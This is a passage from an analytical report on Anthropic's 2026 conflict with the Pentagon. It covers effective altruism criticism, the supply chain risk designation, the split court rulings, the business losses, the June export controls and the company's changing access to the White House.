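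More writers took up the theme once the shares began trading in November. Shultz objects to newly rich people who think they know better than everyone else where money should go. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, argues that utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on overall welfare, can easily convince themselves that what suits them is good for everyone. She also repeats a former employee's recollection that an Anthropic interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. If it did, Anthropic was selecting staff partly for their willingness to give, which effective altruists prize, and that would tie the company to the movement more closely than any friendship. But this is one man's memory of an interview in the company's early days.

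*How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) is by an economist who thinks effective altruism took its best ideas from her field. Development economists were running controlled trials of anti-poverty programs before the movement existed, and three of them won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2019. Scharpf credits Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demands, but says that promising to give away billions doesn't excuse building something the company itself describes as a possible danger to humanity.

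These critics and the Trump administration want opposite things. Sacks thinks effective altruists are trying to strangle the AI industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that they have grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Anthropic can't satisfy both, because building faster supports Williams's case and calling for everyone to slow down supports Sacks's.

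## Did effective altruism cause the Pentagon's break with Anthropic?

The effective altruism (EA) label probably didn't cause the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, because the Pentagon wanted a contract change from the company in February 2026. Hegseth did attack effective altruism in the February 27 post that ordered Anthropic's punishment, so if the label ever did the company serious harm, it was most likely here. The label may have made the punishment somewhat harsher, but Anthropic's public criticism and left-wing image explain the harshness better.

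### From security clearance to blacklist

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, uses the government's records to describe what followed. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

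The two usage limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, applied throughout, but Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". In a memo on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. That section of the memo was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

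Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, from December to March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Amodei's arguments were largely practical. He said existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

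Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either use Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was true, the two sides disagreed more about who would decide how the military used Claude than about the uses themselves.

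Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

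Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

The Pentagon did the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk on March 2, Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

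### What Trump and Hegseth wrote

Trump called Anthropic "radical left" twice and "woke" once, and called the people there "Leftwing nut jobs", but he didn't mention effective altruism. Hegseth referred to it twice, once as "sanctimonious rhetoric" and once with the pun "defective altruism", and never called the company left-wing.

Trump and Hegseth made almost the same complaint about Anthropic's conduct. Both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Trump objected that it was putting its terms of service above the Constitution, and Hegseth that it was putting them above the lives of troops. They wrote on the same afternoon and blamed different ideologies for the same behavior, which suggests that the behavior was the real grievance. Hegseth cited Trump's post, so their agreement isn't independent. However, he had complained to Amodei three days earlier about suppliers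 holding a veto over the Pentagon, and Lin's account of that meeting has no mention of effective altruism.

Hegseth wrote that Anthropic had "cloaked" itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism, and that its "true objective" was a veto over military operations. Taken literally, he was accusing the company of hiding behind effective altruism rather than believing in it.

Michael's memo is better evidence of the official reasons, because it was the only analysis behind the designation. In the passages Lin's order quotes, he objected to the contract terms and claimed that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He also said it had used the talks for publicity, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He mentioned neither effective altruism nor the left. But an official who expects a lawsuit has good reason to leave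 any prejudice out of a memo, so the omission doesn't prove he had none.

Amodei didn't blame effective altruism either. In an internal memo published by The Information, he told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company hadn't supported Trump, had backed AI regulation, and had held to its limits. He may have preferred not to mention a connection he usually plays down.

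### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as explained in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2011 | 2018 |
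| Whom it guards against | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or "subvert" a national security system | sabotage or "manipulate" information technology |
| Court | federal district court in California | federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | unlawful (August 27, 2026) | lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |

Lin heard the California case, which also covered the two social media posts. In March, her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the 2011 law. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by lawful means. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, although she rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

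To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment. Lin found evidence of this in the posts and in Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without those statements, and Lin held that it had failed to show this. The Pentagon had accepted the usage limits for two years, and its records showed no one calling Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

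Lin also held that the 2011 law is about covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it can't change or shut off a model once the military has installed it. The government stopped relying on Michael's warning and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

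The process was also flawed. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he left this out of his letters. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government punished Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond, which Lin found unconstitutional.

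The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court thought a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of military purchasing during a war. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

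In September, Judges Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Those refusals had stopped government users more than once, and a recent dispute about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. The judges read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive, so Anthropic's conduct can make it a supply chain risk even if its reasons are good.

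Lin had found the same kind of incident much less alarming. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. After an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the military operation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had advocated AI safeguards since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. The judges noted Hegseth's "sanctimonious rhetoric"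 but thought such language is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official's action is lawful.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, which doesn't describe a company openly enforcing its contract. Since she concluded that the law didn't authorize the designation, she didn't need to decide whether it was retaliation for speech.

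Each side has defenders. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed the other way. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

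The two courts disagreed about motive partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to show that its speech was the cause. Either is hard to prove when a company refuses a demand and criticizes it in the same week. Lin was also judging a wider set of measures, including Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But that difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because she also found the formal designation retaliatory, and Hegseth had made it under both laws on the same day.

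### What remains in force

The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon systems, as a direct supplier and through other contractors. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other federal agencies and stops the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. MeriTalk described a similar split in April, after the first decisions in the two cases. The government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

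On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court hadn't ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch, but that is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. Even if Anthropic wins, the judges could follow Henderson and decide only what the 2018 law means, without addressing Hegseth's motives.

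### The usage limits

The Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude and the severity of the punishment need separate explanations. The punishment also included branding Anthropic a danger to national security, extending the ban to civilian agencies, and telling contractors to boycott the company. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally just end the contract. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasts the Pentagon's actions with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

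The usage limits explain the break almost by themselves. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded only that Anthropic accept the new terms. If it had, he would have had little reason to drop a product he had just praised. In April all three D.C. Circuit judges, including Henderson, described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The limits were two years old, so the break also required the Pentagon's new policy, but that policy applied to every AI supplier.

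Lin doubted that accepting the terms would have saved Anthropic. The government's lawyers had told her the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that signing wouldn't have helped. This is one of her weaker points, because the lawyers were defending a decision months after Hegseth had made it, and at the time he and Michael had both acted as though signing would end the dispute.

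But the limits can't explain why the punishment was so severe. The Pentagon could have accepted Amodei's offer to help it change suppliers. The government argued that ordinary procurement rules wouldn't keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. That concern might justify some formal exclusion, although Michael didn't mention it in his memo. It doesn't explain why the Treasury had to give up Claude too, or the boycott, which the government admitted had no basis in law.

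An earlier dispute suggests that refusing the Pentagon doesn't always lead to a blacklist. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the conflict to one over Project Maven, the military AI program. Google, which didn't have the EA label, decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested, and the first Trump administration didn't designate it a supply chain risk. The comparison is loose because different officials were in charge and Google left voluntarily, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay on its own terms.

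### Public criticism

The Pentagon would probably still have stopped buying Claude if Amodei had refused privately. Hegseth's threat concerned the contract terms, and he didn't offer to drop it if Anthropic kept quiet. He also made it two days before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal can't have caused it. Amodei's earlier criticism could have contributed, since he had already published his January essay and discussed the subject with The New York Times.

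The dates can't show much more than this, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a refusal and a criticism, and the deadline would have expired the next day whatever he published. Lin and the D.C. Circuit both relied on the timing but reached opposite conclusions.

Public criticism better explains the severity of the punishment. In his own memo, Michael blamed that criticism for raising the risk. Hegseth also announced the punishment on social media before officials had completed the analysis that was supposed to justify it, which makes more sense if he wanted to make an example of the company. Lin thought the government was publicly punishing Anthropic while still trying to reach a deal in private.

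A less sinister possibility is that Hegseth escalated to get better terms, not to take revenge for criticism. In that case, Michael would have sent his "very close" email to check whether the pressure had worked. That could explain why the two of them threatened so much and kept talking. Such pressure would still be hard to justify under a law meant for genuine security risks, but it would have worked the same way on a company with no connection to effective altruism.

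### Effective altruism and the left-wing image

If Anthropic had kept the same limits, it would probably have lost the Pentagon's business even without the EA label or a reputation for left-wing politics. Both associations were well known while the Pentagon was buying Claude. Sacks attacked Anthropic's ties to effective altruism on his podcast in May 2025, and the Pentagon awarded the company its $200 million agreement two months later. Officials could have declined the agreement then if they had found those ties unacceptable.

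The best evidence for an ideological cause is Hegseth's January memo, which dismisses "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. He may well have had effective altruists in mind, and his hostility could have helped produce the demand that Anthropic refused. But he made the same demand of every supplier, and Anthropic was blacklisted because it refused. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting.

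Effective altruism might also have contributed to the break by influencing Claude itself. The D.C. Circuit's majority discussed Claude's constitution, which Askell helps write, and treated the model's ability to refuse tasks as part of the risk. So people with ties to effective altruism helped shape something the judges objected to. However, the principles the court mentioned, such as respect for privacy and political freedom, are not specific to the movement. Any effect would also have come from how Anthropic builds Claude, not from the company being labeled effective altruist.

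Anthropic also had supporters outside effective altruism. Catholic theologians, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in court. Many of them may have objected to the government's methods without agreeing with Anthropic's usage limits.

Anthropic's left-wing image is a more plausible reason for the severity of the response. Trump extended the ban from the Pentagon to agencies that have nothing to do with war, and he called the company left-wing three times in the post giving the order. He probably would not have gone so far against a company he considered friendly, even if it had refused the same contract term. But this inference rests on a few insults, and Trump also gave the terms of service as a reason.

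There is less evidence that the EA label made the punishment more severe. Hegseth used it in the post that ordered the boycott, the most extreme measure, so it may have helped him present a contract dispute as a betrayal. But he also accused Anthropic of "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and those charges would have served the same purpose. His order would have been just as broad without the two references to effective altruism.

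The government's later behavior also makes it hard to believe that officials considered effective altruists too dangerous to work with. In April, less than two months after the posts, senior White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model. At about the same time, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

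Hegseth's mention of effective altruism helped Anthropic in one respect, because Lin quoted it as part of her evidence that the government was punishing the company for its rhetoric and ideology, which the First Amendment forbids.

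## How much business did the government's measures cost?

Losing government and defense work probably cost Anthropic less than 2% of its 2026 revenue, because it had only recently begun selling much to those customers. Losing commercial customers scared off by the measures could have cost it several times as much. In March, Anthropic's finance chief warned a court that the measures could cost the company billions of dollars, but the judge blocked most of them before anyone could tell whether he was right.

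### What Anthropic sold to the government

Anthropic's best-known federal contract was its two-year Pentagon agreement of July 2025, which was capped at $200 million. The Pentagon could have spent far less than that. The military also used Claude through other companies' platforms, and defense contractors built it into their own products.

Civilian sales were newer. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. Two months later Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal that made Claude available to executive agencies, Congress and the courts.

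All this brought in little money. Government agency contracts made up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). If that refers to 2025, agencies paid the company less than $46 million. (The figure may leave out government use that Anthropic sold through contractors and cloud companies.)

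But the business was growing very fast. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that annual recurring revenue (ongoing sales scaled up to a year) from these customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. The Standard reports that Anthropic expected more than half a billion dollars of this revenue in 2026 and multiple billions within five years. The ban therefore threatened expected sales much more than existing ones.

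### What the agencies did

Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's February 27 order. Internal instructions at the State Department were "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", according to records that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed.

| Customer | Response to the order | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | told staff to remove Claude within 180 days | had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere by June |
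| GSA | suspended Claude and ended the government-wide deal | Judge Lin ruled its action unlawful |
| Treasury, State, Homeland Security, Energy, the federal personnel office and two regulators | ended or barred use of Claude | Lin ruled their actions unlawful |
| Health, Veterans Affairs, Commerce, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA | cut off at least some access | Lin found no proof of a final decision to stop; NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April |

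Lin's injunction of March 26 restored the agencies' legal position from before Trump's order, leaving them free to return to Claude or buy something else. The government later argued that Anthropic didn't need protection, since its valuation had risen and it still had its federal contracts. Lin replied that this was the result of her injunction. The exchange suggests that most of the civilian contracts survived, though an agency can keep a contract and hardly use it.

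Some of the government's continued use of Anthropic's models earned the company nothing. When Anthropic gave agencies access to Mythos in the spring, it committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is therefore better evidence of official attitudes than of sales.

The Pentagon's departure is the clearest loss. Lin's injunction left the military free to stop using Anthropic, and the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon announced in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single supplier. Much of that work may not come back, even if the litigation ends well for Anthropic.

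### What Anthropic told the court

Anthropic sued on March 9, ten days after the ban, and three of its executives described the damage in sworn statements. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk. He thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

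Rao's largest estimate, which covered the whole business, was that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He had adjusted this figure for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of those actions. On the widest reading, Hegseth's post barred any company with military business from dealing with Anthropic at all. Because of the adjustment, the estimate was closer to an average of the possible outcomes than to the worst case. For example, a customer that pays $100 million a year and has a one in five chance of reading the post that way would add $20 million to the estimate.

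Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave examples of what customers were already doing:

- A partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration, which ended Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in further sales.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million deal.
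- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million.

The executives also cited two financial firms that wanted the right to exit contracts worth $80 million, and a cancelled sales meeting. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them.

The explanation given by the technology company that halved its contract is especially useful, because it blamed the dispute with the Pentagon rather than effective altruism. The company said the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude.

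Several of the other examples may not have led to lost business. A customer can resume a paused deal, and a firm that insists on exit rights may never use them. The answers presumably reassured some of the 100 or so customers who asked questions. The statements date from the most confusing weeks of the dispute, when customers had just seen Hegseth's sweeping post and a much narrower formal notice.

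Investors were nervous too, and Rao told the court that the government's actions could undermine their confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Events plainly contradicted only this part of the forecast. Less than three months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion at two and a half times its February valuation.

Anthropic had good reason to stress the harm, because to get an urgent injunction a company has to show that it will suffer damage that money can't repair later. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) said that private contracts worth "hundreds of millions of dollars in the near-term" were in doubt. Four days earlier, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) had reassured customers that the designation left "the vast majority" of them unaffected.

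These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because Amodei was describing what the notice legally covered, while the lawsuit was also about what customers feared. But each statement suited its audience. The executives were under oath, which should discourage invented examples but does much less to keep a forecast realistic. The government submitted nothing to rebut Rao's figures, so Lin accepted them without having to choose between competing estimates.

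### The forecasts beside actual sales

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and this table uses that total. "Multiple billions" could mean almost anything above $1 billion, so the table assumes $2 billion to $5 billion.

| Business at risk | Amount | Share of 2026 revenue |
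|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, if fully spent over two years | $100 million a year | 0.2% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year | about 0.3% |
| All expected public sector sales | more than $500 million a year | about 1% |
| Pentagon-related revenue, on Rao's estimate | $200 million to $900 million | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| The whole business, on Rao's estimate | $2 billion to $5 billion | 4% to 10% |

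The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some losses twice.

Even the largest estimate is now a modest share of Anthropic's sales, because the company has grown so quickly since March. At its first-quarter pace, Anthropic would have sold about $19 billion in all of 2026, and a loss of $2 billion to $5 billion would have been 11% to 26% of that.

The damage in dollars may still have grown. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so losing a customer also meant losing its growth. If the company that cut its contract by $5 million would otherwise have increased its spending at the average rate, the cut would be costing Anthropic $45 million a year by the following spring. Percentages based on the March figures could therefore be too low.

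Strong sales also don't show that Rao exaggerated. His forecast assumed that the government's measures would stand, but Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic after less than four weeks. In August she still treated the billions as what Anthropic would lose if she lifted the injunction. Only the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude has lasted long enough to test, and it affects the smaller sums in the table.

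The sales figures make a loss of $10 billion in one quarter very hard to believe, but they can't distinguish between a loss of $2 billion and no loss at all. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the ban. If the ban cost it $2 billion that quarter, revenue would have grown 187% without the ban, which is high but not absurd for a company that had just grown 132%. If the ban cost it $10 billion, revenue would have grown 356% without the ban, and Anthropic would have needed enough computing power to serve nearly twice as many sales.

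The EA label can explain only part of whatever Anthropic lost, because the Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude over the usage limits anyway. But the largest estimate of the losses depended on Hegseth's boycott, which he announced in the same post that mocked effective altruism. If the label made him even slightly more willing to order the boycott, it contributed to the alarm among commercial customers, who accounted for most of the money at stake.

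### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

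The government was worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The controls lasted 19 days. Lutnick withdrew them on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and customers could use Fable again the next day.

Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of the direct cost. All 19 days fell in the second quarter, when sales were growing fastest and averaged $127 million a day, or about $2.4 billion over 19 days. If Fable and Mythos normally brought in a tenth of that, and half of the affected customers' spending moved to other Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $120 million, or roughly 0.2% of its revenue for the year. The tenth and the half are guesses, but even if the two models brought in half of all sales and nobody switched to another Claude model, the loss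 would have been $1.2 billion.

The damage to customers' trust may have lasted longer, because they had learned that the government could, with almost no warning, cut off a model they relied on. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order fueled concern among AI developers and their customers about how far officials would go. Being offline for almost three weeks probably also contributed to Fable's weak adoption, which Ramp partly blamed for Anthropic's slow summer.

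There is some reason to suspect that Anthropic's enemies were behind the order. Export law had never restricted mere access to an AI model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision, but that the law didn't require them to.

However, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Hostility to Anthropic could explain why it got an order rather than a request, but so could timing, because customers were already using Anthropic's models while OpenAI was still rolling out its own. Either way, the officials' stated complaint was about weak safeguards, not effective altruism.

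### What Anthropic told investors

By October, Anthropic was selling shares, so it had reason to play down the same dangers. Even so, about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 describe threats to the business, according to Nolan.

Anthropic later described the February measures much more mildly than it had in court, saying it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In March, Rao had spoken of billions. Some of the change was reasonable, since Lin had blocked most of the measures and sales had risen sharply since then. Still, someone who read only the later statement might have thought the problem was minor, although the court statements had made it sound like a serious danger to Anthropic.

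Anthropic's warnings about commercial customers are more unusual. Deccan Chronicle compares them with those of SpaceX, which told investors that good relations with government agencies were critical to its business. SpaceX was worried about losing the government as a customer, whereas Anthropic, which earns less than 1% of its revenue from agencies, warned that official attitudes could harm its relationships with commercial customers and partners. It said the Pentagon fight could damage its reputation however the lawsuits end, and that customers might demand extra protection in their contracts, much as the two financial firms had done in the spring.

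Anthropic also told investors that officials might treat it worse than its rivals. Without naming Trump, it said that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It said it could face investigations, selective enforcement of rules and unfair treatment in government contracts, and that the export controls could return. It also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. The company said it nevertheless expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out about AI policy.

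One risk is to staff rather than sales. Anthropic warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, the government approved 219 people to work at Anthropic on H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers. That is only about 4% of its 5,300 employees, and some may have left. But researchers are hard to replace, and other employees may hold other types of visa.

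None of the warnings these reporters quote mentions effective altruism. Anthropic attributes the political risk to its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives", and only "stated values" comes close. The term could still appear elsewhere in such a long filing, and Anthropic, which usually plays down its ties to the movement, would be reluctant to mention them to investors. But its lawyers did list human extinction and the chief executive's reputation as risks. If they had thought effective altruism was driving customers away, they would have had a strong legal reason to list that too.

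## What influence in Washington did Anthropic lose, and what did it keep?

Anthropic fell out with the Trump administration several times in 2026, but by December officials were working with it again. It probably lost some months of access to the president, and the effective altruism label may be part of the reason. Its policy defeats have simpler explanations. Political goodwill can't be measured in money, so the best signs of it are who agrees to meet Anthropic's executives, whether the policies it supports succeed, and who defends it when it is in trouble.

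### Access to the White House

Amodei gave Trump a personal reason to dislike him before any of the disputes began. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* reports that he called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. In December 2025, two months after Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, Amodei went to Washington to repair relations. Semafor reports that he met administration officials and senators from both parties, and that Anthropic stressed a goal it shared with Trump, winning the AI race against China. The trip doesn't seem to have achieved much, because less than three months later Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

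Some months before September 2026, White House officials judged Amodei "a little too weird" to meet Trump. This is the clearest case of Anthropic losing access over something other than its policies, but effective altruism may not have been the reason. Amodei's manner is odd enough that Saturday Night Live mocked his personality as well as his views on AI safety (Curi and Caputo 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump*).

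Other officials became much friendlier in April, when they wanted access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had just announced. It was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave it only to selected customers. On April 17, seven weeks after the blacklisting, Amodei met with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Bessent, the Treasury secretary. One worry was that hackers with a similar tool could break into the financial system, and the Treasury was among the agencies that wanted to use Mythos for defense before that happened.

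Before the meeting, both sides wanted to keep the fight with the Pentagon separate, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Afterwards the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive". One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. Another complained that the company was using its "cyber weapon" to find friends in government, and added, "They're succeeding." According to Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026), a source close to the talks said it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without the new model.

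The improvement in relations didn't extend to Trump. When reporters asked him about the meeting, he answered "Who?", according to Gizmodo's *Trump, When Asked About White House Meeting with Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. Sacks, no longer the AI czar, told his podcast audience to take the Mythos warning seriously, but he also said that whenever Anthropic scares people, you have to ask whether it is part of a "Chicken Little routine" (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic has lost influence here, because a company suspected of raising false alarms has to work harder to be believed. But the loss comes from its years of public warnings, and Sacks would presumably ask the same question about any company that had issued as many.

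Relations soured again in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's best models. In September, after Amodei and the heads of rival companies called for slower development, Trump attacked Amodei personally. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counts three attacks on AI safety rules in three days. In one post Trump called Amodei a "perfect little angel", which Stanciuc read as sarcasm.

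Two weeks later, on September 27, Trump and Amodei had a private dinner at the White House, as CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* confirms. It was their first one-on-one meeting. Trump had invited Amodei after a state dinner that Amodei missed because of a scheduling conflict. Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had sat on either side of Trump at that dinner.

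The dinner is a useful test of whether the EA label hurt Anthropic politically, because the memo about the "Anthropic knot", written with Trump in mind, had begun circulating in the White House that same week. Trump may never have read it, or he may have read it and been curious, but Amodei still got the meeting.

The earlier advice against a meeting may have done more harm. Curi and Caputo call time with Trump "priceless for any company", given how much his moods and friendships matter in this administration. If Amodei had met Trump in the spring, the Commerce Department might have asked Anthropic to limit its models in June, as the administration asked OpenAI, instead of ordering it to. Nobody can show that this would have happened, but it is the most plausible way a reputation for weirdness could have seriously hurt the company.

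### State laws

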